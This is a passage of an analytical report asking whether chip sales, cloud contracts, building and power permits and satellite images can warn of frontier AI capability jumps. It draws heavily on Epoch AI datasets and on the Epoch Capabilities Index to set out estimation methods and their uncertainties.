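# Can purchasing and contracting records give early warning of frontier AI capability jumps?

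## What the records are and what counts as a warning

AI developers train their most capable models in private, and outsiders usually learn what a new model can do only when the developer releases it. The equipment is harder to hide. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialized chips, buildings to hold them and as much electricity as a small city, and someone has to order all of it months or years in advance. Those orders leave sales figures, cloud contracts, building permits, customs entries and tender notices. In this report, "purchasing and contracting records" means all such documents and data, whether they come from buying, leasing, building or tendering.

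The question is whether an analyst can use purchasing and contracting records to give early warning of a sudden advance, meaning a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) that arrives well ahead of the trend. With a few months' notice, a government institute could hire testers and prepare secure facilities, and a company that runs critical software could make repairs sooner.

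The case for trying rests on how compute, the calculation that AI chips do, differs from the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that data and algorithms are very easy to copy, while chips are physical objects, a handful of firms dominate the key steps of making them, and large installations are easy to detect and count. Among the policies they list is using public information about compute to estimate an actor's current and future AI capabilities. They also caution that compute alone does not determine capability, which is the main difficulty with using purchasing and contracting records for early warning.

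### The chain from order to release

A chip passes through several stages between the purchase order and the finished model, and each stage leaves different evidence with different people.

| Stage | Records | Who can usually read them |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Chip makers' sales and forecasts, cloud contracts, government tenders | Investors and the public in outline; the contracting parties in full |
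| Delivery | Customs entries, trade statistics, shipment estimates | Customs agencies in detail; the public in totals |
| Installation | Building and power permits, satellite images | Local regulators, utilities and the public; intelligence agencies with sharper images |
| Experiments | Usage logs and bills | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Training | Usage logs, electricity demand, any reports that the law requires | The developer, its cloud provider and the utility; sometimes a regulator |
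| Testing | Test agreements and results | The developer and the testers it chooses, sometimes a government body |
| Release | Announcements, prices, benchmark scores | Everyone |

The stages overlap. Builders break ground before the chips arrive, and researchers run experiments on old machines while the new ones are in transit. The chain also continues after release, because running a model takes chips too, and the hall used to train a model can be used for the following year to answer customers' questions. A purchase therefore does not show whether the chips are meant for developing a new model or running an existing one.

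Outsiders can see much of the early stages. *AI data centers*, a collection of data and reports from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines permits with satellite images. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The largest of these facilities go from empty land to operation in under two years. Trade data can expose even shipments that the parties wanted to hide. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported figures suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Such figures identify the country and the route, but not the developer that received the chips.

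The middle of the chain is much harder to see. Experiments, training and most testing happen inside the developer's own systems or its cloud provider's, and these stages determine whether purchased capacity produces a much better model. Governments could make some of this visible to regulators. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud providers and developers report the compute they use for training. Without such rules, an outside analyst has to infer what happens in the middle from what is visible at the two ends.

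### Counting chips and compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Computing capacity is the number of FLOP that a set of chips can perform each second. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training.

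Purchase records are evidence of how much computing capacity a company has. Forecasting a particular model also requires an estimate of the compute used to train it, which is the capacity multiplied by the training time and by the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40 percent of rated speed would deliver about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the owner allocated half the chips to customers instead, the training compute would halve, but the purchase records would be the same.

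Chip counts are misleading unless they are converted into computing capacity. Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Josh You of Epoch reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing capacity of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips. This conversion is imperfect, because an H100-equivalent reflects arithmetic speed, while running a finished model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

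### What counts as a capability jump

Identifying an advance requires a scale to measure it on. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, work poorly over long periods because, according to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of each one within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method, which resembles one used in educational testing to compare students who took different exams. One of the method's stated uses is detecting rapid accelerations in capability.

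The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not compute or release dates. This is an advantage for a test of purchasing records, because the evidence used for the forecast is not also used to measure the outcome.

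Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A model tuned to popular benchmarks can also score higher than its general ability warrants.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the highest ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. As a working definition, a capability jump is a new frontier model that scores at least about three months ahead of the earlier trend, which is 3.5 points at a rate of 14 points a year.

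That threshold is close to the noise in the scores. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either side of its score. Epoch AI also calculated a range for the next record-setting model, which that month extended to about five points above the trend line. A score 3.5 points above the line could therefore be ordinary scatter. But none of the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 was as much as two points above the line. The line was fitted to those same 13 models, however, which makes the fit look better than it is.

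The choice of "earlier trend" matters at least as much as the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini falls slightly below the trend line for reasoning models, but at release it was about four points above the line for the older kind of model, which is a jump under any reading of the definition. Forecasters who want to be held to account therefore have to name the trend line beforehand.

ECI estimates are also least certain for very strong models, which are the ones a warning is about, at least until someone writes harder tests. In a deliberately simplified calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* converts a score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark into an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95 percent into 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95 percent because the test has few questions left that could separate one strong model from another.

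A model's score also depends on the version of the index. In November 2026 Epoch replaced the index's statistical method with a Bayesian one, which yields a probability distribution for each model's capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a benefit. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average, though that is still more than a quarter of the jump threshold. In October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had reported Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. After the revision, Astra alone held the previous record, at 169, with a 72 percent probability of being the more capable of the two.

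Claude Fable 5.2 shows how easily the versions get mixed. It scored 174 on the new method when Anthropic released it on November 9, while the trend projected from September's data, on the old method, was just under 168 for that date. That looks like a lead of six points, but the two figures come from different fits. Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend, so it is safe to say the model is ahead, but measuring by how much requires a trend refitted to the new scores. Tim H (2026) also objects to the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The fit cannot handle a perfect score and trims it to 99.9 percent, which most affects models that have maxed out a benchmark.

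### What a usable warning contains

A usable warning specifies an event, a period and a probability, and leaves enough time to act. For example, an analyst might write on January 1 that there is a 20 percent chance that some developer will release a model between April 1 and September 30 that is at least 3.5 ECI points above the trend fitted to December's data. By October, anyone can check whether it happened. A warning such as "A huge new cluster is coming, so expect a breakthrough" can't be checked or used, because it doesn't define a breakthrough or give a period or probability.

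Lead time is the interval between when a record becomes readable and the event. How much is enough depends on who has to act, since arranging a test may take weeks and passing a regulation can take years. The measured lead time also depends on which date counts as the event. The ECI measures models that people can test, which are mostly released ones, and a developer may have been using a model internally for months before its release. An analyst who counts to the release date will overstate the time available for any danger that begins inside the company.

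Much confusion about purchasing records comes from treating four separate claims as one.

The claim that computing capacity will grow is the easiest to support. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a record that confirms the growth adds little to what an analyst already expects.

Whether a given developer will have the capacity depends on contracts, because the company that buys the chips is often a cloud provider, which may lease them to several developers or keep them for itself. National totals do not identify the developer either. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States, where any one shipment could be for any of several rival developers.

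Whether the resulting model will be much better is harder to predict, because the growth rates of purchases and capability can move in opposite directions for a year or more. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Over the same period the ECI trend more than doubled its pace, and the change coincided with reasoning models, which are trained and used in a new way. An analyst who had watched only chip sales would have seen a slowdown. Compute is still relevant, since the chips of 2023 may well have powered the models of 2024 and 2025, and reasoning methods also use a great deal of compute.

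The last claim concerns the date. Construction can run late, a training run can fail, and a developer can hold back a finished model for testing or commercial reasons, and each possible delay makes the date less certain.

A warning of a jump by a named developer is correct only if all four claims are true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Satellite images of a half-built hall may make the first claim nearly certain while barely changing the probability of the third.

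### The vocabulary of warning

The base rate is how often an event happens in a period of a given length. If jumps happened in one half-year out of ten, a forecaster should start from a 10 percent chance of a jump in any given half-year, before seeing any purchasing or contracting records. Forecasters often go wrong by ignoring the base rate when the evidence looks impressive.

A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by a jump within the stated period, and a miss is a jump that came without a warning. Without a stated period, no warning could be counted as a false alarm, because the jump might still come. An analyst can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does to the people who act on the warnings.

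The likelihood ratio is how much more often a signal appears before a jump than when no jump is coming. A signal with a ratio of one is worthless as a warning. Record chip sales probably come close to that, because in a market growing this fast nearly every quarter sets a record. If one developer suddenly leases far more capacity than its usual growth would require, that signal could have a higher ratio, since it should be rarer when no jump is coming. The probability of a jump after a signal appears depends on both the ratio and the base rate of jumps, and when jumps are rare even a fairly good signal will produce more false alarms than hits.

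Records that stem from the same decision are not independent evidence. For example, a chip order, a building permit and a power contract for one site may all follow from one company's decision to build there. Together they make it more certain that the site is real, but the second and third records add very little to the first as evidence that the model trained there will be unusually capable.

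## Chip orders, shipments and cloud contracts

No developer publishes a full inventory of the chips it uses, so analysts estimate how many chips the designers sold, then which companies own them, and then which developers use them. Epoch AI maintains a public dataset for each step and explains its methods. Errors in each estimate carry over to the next, so the least certain estimate is the one an early warning needs, the capacity of a single developer.

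### How many chips were sold

Chip designers report revenue every quarter but rarely report how many chips they sold. To estimate that number for Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $111 billion from February to October 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives tell investors on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. Prices are the weak point of this method because large buyers negotiate them privately. For the GB200, one of Nvidia's flagship processors of 2025, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000.

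The model's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million. An error of about 15 percent on Blackwell is small for an outside estimate, but it affects the chips that matter most, since one GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

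Counting Google's custom chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), takes more guesswork because Google designs them but buys them through Broadcom, whose AI revenue also includes networking equipment and chips for other customers. Broadcom attributes 65 to 70 percent of that revenue to custom chips, and Epoch AI estimates how much of that portion came from Google. Epoch then estimates the price of each chip from the cost of materials and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For the TPU v7, this gives $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. One research firm had put the price at $8,000, at which the same revenue would represent 50 percent more chips than at Epoch's median.

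The method is less reliable where a company reports no usable revenue. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large sites. Amazon then disclosed a total of 1.4 million. For the Chinese company Huawei, the dataset relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

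Broadcom's results for the third quarter of 2026 show that the growth rate depends heavily on what is measured. AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the three months to August 2, up 54 percent on the previous quarter, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). If custom chips still made up 65 to 70 percent of that, customers spent about $11 billion on them, enough to buy at least 900,000 TPUs at v7 prices. Josh You's estimate of roughly 800,000 TPUs is consistent with this and leaves some revenue for other customers' chips. From much the same evidence, an analyst could report growth of 54 percent in revenue, 65 percent in the number of TPUs or 100 percent in their computing capacity.

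Even the doubling is weak evidence that a much better model is coming. Epoch AI notes that TPU factories switch quickly from one generation to the next, so computing capacity can jump when a stronger chip enters production, regardless of developers' plans. It is also uncertain which company will receive the chips. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the company had delivered TPU v7 in high volume to both Anthropic and Google. Analysts can therefore no longer attribute every TPU to Google.

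A chip's type also doesn't establish what it will be used for. Tan described TPU v7 as optimized for inference (running finished models), while Epoch AI classes it as a training chip. Broadcom also began shipping Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom chip. In CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan said it can run frontier models at half the cost of a standard AI chip, which suggests that OpenAI wants it largely for serving customers.

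### Component orders as an earlier signal

AI chips depend on inputs from a few suppliers, who see demand before the chip's designer records a sale. The most closely watched inputs are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on one base. Most of that packaging uses CoWoS, a process run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In its components dataset, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's silicon about ten weeks before the sale and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Installation then takes roughly six weeks to six months. Component activity could therefore precede working chips by about three to eight months.

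Packaging capacity also limits how many chips the industry can make. Industry estimates put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected by the end of 2026. A forecast of chip sales that would require more capacity than this is probably wrong.

These figures are much less useful for spotting a surge. Epoch AI draws a straight line between year-end estimates of packaging capacity, so a sudden mid-year expansion would not show. It infers each designer's component use from chip sales, so those numbers cannot forecast the same sales. The figures are better suited to checking sales estimates against component supply, one of the uses listed in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Advance notice would require the suppliers' order books, which are private.

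Memory revenue is public, but it can be misleading. Epoch AI estimates the size of the whole market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. This estimate fell from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then recovered to $7.9 billion, even though the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. Components can also sit in unsold chips. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200 processors at the end of 2025, probably while it waited for permission to export them to China.

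### Who owns them

Most chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets. Nvidia regularly tells investors that about half its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, but it doesn't disclose each one's share. Epoch AI estimates these shares by combining outside analysts' estimates with the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11 percent. Keeping that figure for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year of rapid AI expansion, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13 percent.

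According to Epoch AI's calculations in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

Ownership is easiest to estimate when a company does little besides rent out AI chips and must file public accounts. CoreWeave, the largest of these specialized cloud companies, reported 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts this to 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000, by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. At typical rental prices, that fleet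 would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Roughly a quarter of the compute Nvidia sold has no detailed breakdown by owner. Smaller cloud companies and national computing projects probably hold most of it. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the unassigned part is more than 3 million, nearly twice the capacity OpenAI used.

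Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset is also limited as a way to track developers, because it counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so they hardly appear in it.

### Who uses them

To work out which developers use an owner's chips, an analyst needs power disclosures, cloud bills or a judgment about how a large company divides its own chips. The table gives the results for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

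| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's fleet, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A leaked OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's fleet, times an estimated share |
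| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Company statements about two sites |

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts can be converted into an estimate of its chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s gives about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity contained the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and allows for a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overhead. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives an estimate similar to the one from power, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

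The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a memo that a competitor wrote to its own investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, which conflicts with spending records showing that Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for custom chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the largest uncertainty is how many of their parent companies' AI chips are used for AI development. Both parent companies also use these chips to select advertisements and recommend content, and neither publishes the split.

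These ranges are wide compared with the changes an analyst hopes to detect. OpenAI's capacity has roughly quadrupled each year, and at that pace its range spans almost five months of normal growth. The estimates also arrive late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented the December 2025 figures in September 2026, after developers had released models trained on that capacity. The dataset is better suited to measuring normal growth than to giving a warning.

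### Why industry totals reveal little about one developer

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but owners had not yet switched all of them on. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation, and that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half.

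The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or 51 percent of 12 million. The 51 percent is probably too high, because a longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. The rest of the world's AI compute went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other uses.

A large change at one developer could go unnoticed in global totals. If OpenAI had secretly doubled its capacity at the end of 2025, it would have needed another 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of the capacity running worldwide differ by 4 million H100-equivalents, depending on how long chips are assumed to take to install. A rise in global sales could also come entirely from companies that are not building frontier models.

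A developer can also gain computing capacity without anyone buying new chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, the parent company of its competitor SpaceXAI. The chips had been running for over a year and SpaceX still owns them, so neither the sales dataset nor the owners dataset would show a change. The deal added nearly a quarter to the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and took the same amount from SpaceXAI. An analyst who assumed that companies keep their best hardware from competitors would have attributed Colossus 1 to SpaceXAI.

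Totals may become more informative if the leading developers take over more of the market. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years. After that, the supply of new chips would increasingly limit their growth.

### How to read a cloud contract

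Sales figures cover chips that already exist, while contracts can show the computing capacity a developer expects to have in a year or more. The contracts need careful reading because companies use similar language to announce very different kinds of promises.

A purchase commitment obliges the buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. At the end of 2025 Meta reported non-cancelable commitments of about $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year in 2029 and 2030. These include expenses other than cloud computing, so Epoch AI uses them only as an upper limit on what Meta might be renting.

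When a company leases equipment or a building, the full obligation normally enters its balance sheet only when the lease starts. Until then, it may appear only in the notes to the accounts. Some deals make the chips even harder to trace. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment platform Augment, describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a company created for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. No one had publicly confirmed at that point that the deal had closed. If it did, Broadcom would record the sale, the new company would own the chips, and Anthropic would use them.

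Cloud providers report these contracts as remaining performance obligations, meaning money customers have agreed to pay for services they have not yet received. This figure can grow by hundreds of billions of dollars before any new chips are running. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years but begins only in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The contract is therefore not evidence about the compute used for a model released in 2026.

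When a deal is for "up to" a certain capacity, part of that capacity is usually optional. *Meet the father of Claude*, on the investor site inter.capital, reports that Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and that the agreement secures up to 5 gigawatts. With Trainium2 chips, 5 gigawatts of IT power would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, three times everything Anthropic used at the end of 2025. But at $10 billion a year, that capacity would cost about 30 cents per H100-equivalent per hour, when long contracts in 2025 cost $1.30 or more. Most likely, the dollar figure is a minimum and the gigawatt figure is a maximum, so neither shows how many chips Anthropic will have in a particular year.

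### One contract, from dollars to chips

SpaceX described its agreement with Anthropic in its S-1, the document that a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. In the passage that Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its larger neighbor, Colossus 2. The fee was lower in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. The passage gives no number of chips, so an analyst has to infer it from the price:

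H100-equivalents = annual payment ÷ (price per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours)

Long-term contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-hour in 2025, and rental prices had risen by around 30 percent by May 2026, so $2 looks like a reasonable assumption. At that price, the annual payment of $15 billion would cover about 860,000 H100-equivalents running all year.

That answer is probably more than twice the true figure. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 processors to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which implies a price of $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, Anthropic's payments would buy about 380,000 H100-equivalents. This fits the physical evidence much better, since Colossus 1 supplies about 280,000 and Anthropic rents only part of Colossus 2. The hourly price is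 the weakest part of the calculation, and a contract with the same seller from the same months is a better guide to it than a market average.

On the lower estimate, the contract raised Anthropic's capacity by about a third of its end-2025 level. The contract is a useful signal because the hardware already existed and could be put to work within weeks. But it gave little notice of the added capacity, because Anthropic and SpaceX reached the agreement in the same month that the ramp began. Any lead time would have to come from the time between getting the chips and releasing a model trained on them.

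The contract is good evidence of how much capacity Anthropic could use in late 2026, but poor evidence of how much it will use in 2028, because either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Three years at the full rate would cost $45 billion, but only about $3.75 billion is firmly committed at any time. SpaceX could take the capacity back for its own models, or Anthropic could leave for a cheaper supplier.

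### Deals that overlap, slip or shrink

Adding up announced deals overstates the total, because the same chips can appear in several deals. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Anthropic rents from Google, which is now renting from SpaceX. The same contract can also appear in both press reports and company disclosures. In October 2025 Meta disclosed $40 billion of cloud contracts, close to the combined value of its previously reported deals with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI could not determine how much the two sets overlap, so adding them might count tens of billions of dollars twice.

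Orders also don't always arrive on time or in full. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. When the racks overheated, customers delayed or cancelled some of those orders. Cloud companies that had already received racks reportedly waited months to use many of them, so for a time even completed sales overstated the capacity in use.

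Press reports of an order's size can be wrong from the start. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that this many chips should cost about $20 billion, including racks and networking. The larger sum may have covered a later expansion or other equipment. An analyst who used normal prices to estimate the number of chips from the $40 billion would have expected about twice as many as Oracle reportedly planned. By April 2026, not all of the 400,000 were in place.

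Later filings can show whether a deal has turned into working capacity. CoreWeave announced a $14.2 billion contract with Meta that runs through 2031, or roughly $2.3 billion a year. It reported $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Two unnamed customers accounted for 45 and 20 percent of that revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10 percent. Epoch AI judges that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's eventual rate, six months after the press first reported the deal.

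## Building permits, power permits and satellite images

A developer can't use the chips it has contracted for until someone has built a hall with enough power and cooling to run them. In the United States, much of that work requires permits that the public can read, and the largest halls are easy to see in satellite images. Analysts combine this evidence to estimate how much computing capacity a site will have and when it will start operating. SemiAnalysis sells such estimates to investors. Epoch AI publishes its own along with the method, so outsiders can check each step.

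### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or another database before looking at satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there and matched them to an Amazon site in Indiana they already knew. A data center can look like a warehouse from above, but the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes it.

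Air quality permits are especially useful. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because the generators pollute, permit applications usually give the number of generators and their capacity. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the total capacity suggests the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because a growing number of the largest AI sites have much less backup. Applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. For a site called Goodnight, Epoch AI also used a tax abatement agreement. These documents describe plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

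Satellite images show what builders have actually done. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which are available only sporadically. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, because installing racks and networks typically takes that long. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch postpones the date. A finished roof therefore gives about five months' notice of new capacity, and land clearing usually gives more than a year.

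### From cooling units to chips

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. After counting the units, an analyst can calculate:

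IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

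The next step is from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. Images don't show which chips are in the building. Unless the company has disclosed the chip type, the method relies on the sales and ownership estimates and assumes that the owner installed the chips it was buying a quarter earlier.

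OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene is a good test because so much evidence about it is public. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, some based on reported capacities and others on cooling equipment or chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. These figures cover the whole facility, including cooling, so an analyst has to remove the overhead before counting chips. The default assumption for sites outside the big cloud companies is that total power is 1.4 times IT power, which leaves 105 megawatts for IT equipment. At 2,090 watts for each GB200, a building would hold about 50,000 processors, or 125,000 H100-equivalents.

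The result is close to the 130,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists for Abilene in September 2025, when the site had just started operating. Epoch projected 1 million for November 2026, which corresponds to eight such buildings and 400,000 processors. The *Financial Times* had reported the same number of processors for the site, but the figures may agree partly because some of the six power estimates started from chip numbers. The total also depends on which estimate is used. At 139 megawatts a building, the campus would hold about 950,000 H100-equivalents, and at 190 it would hold 1.3 million, a difference larger than Colossus 1's entire capacity.

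### How accurate and complete the estimates are

Satellite images have worked better for estimating power use than the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz suggested in late 2024. They argued that the images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type or their power use. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its model's estimate from the images was almost exactly right. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so it may do worse on new sites.

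Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is roughly 70 to 140 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. For sites that have held the record for computing capacity, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.3 and allows three months either way on the opening date. The chips at a few of those sites were disclosed directly. For other sites, it uses a factor of 1.5 and six months. There has been little time to test the longer projections, since the database opened to the public only in November 2025, with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

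Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first took the units for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers saw that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. With 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, the site could have run about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of GB200s, four times the 450,000 that Epoch AI lists for it at startup in April 2026. An analyst who accepted the first estimate could have raised a false alarm about the largest data center in the world.

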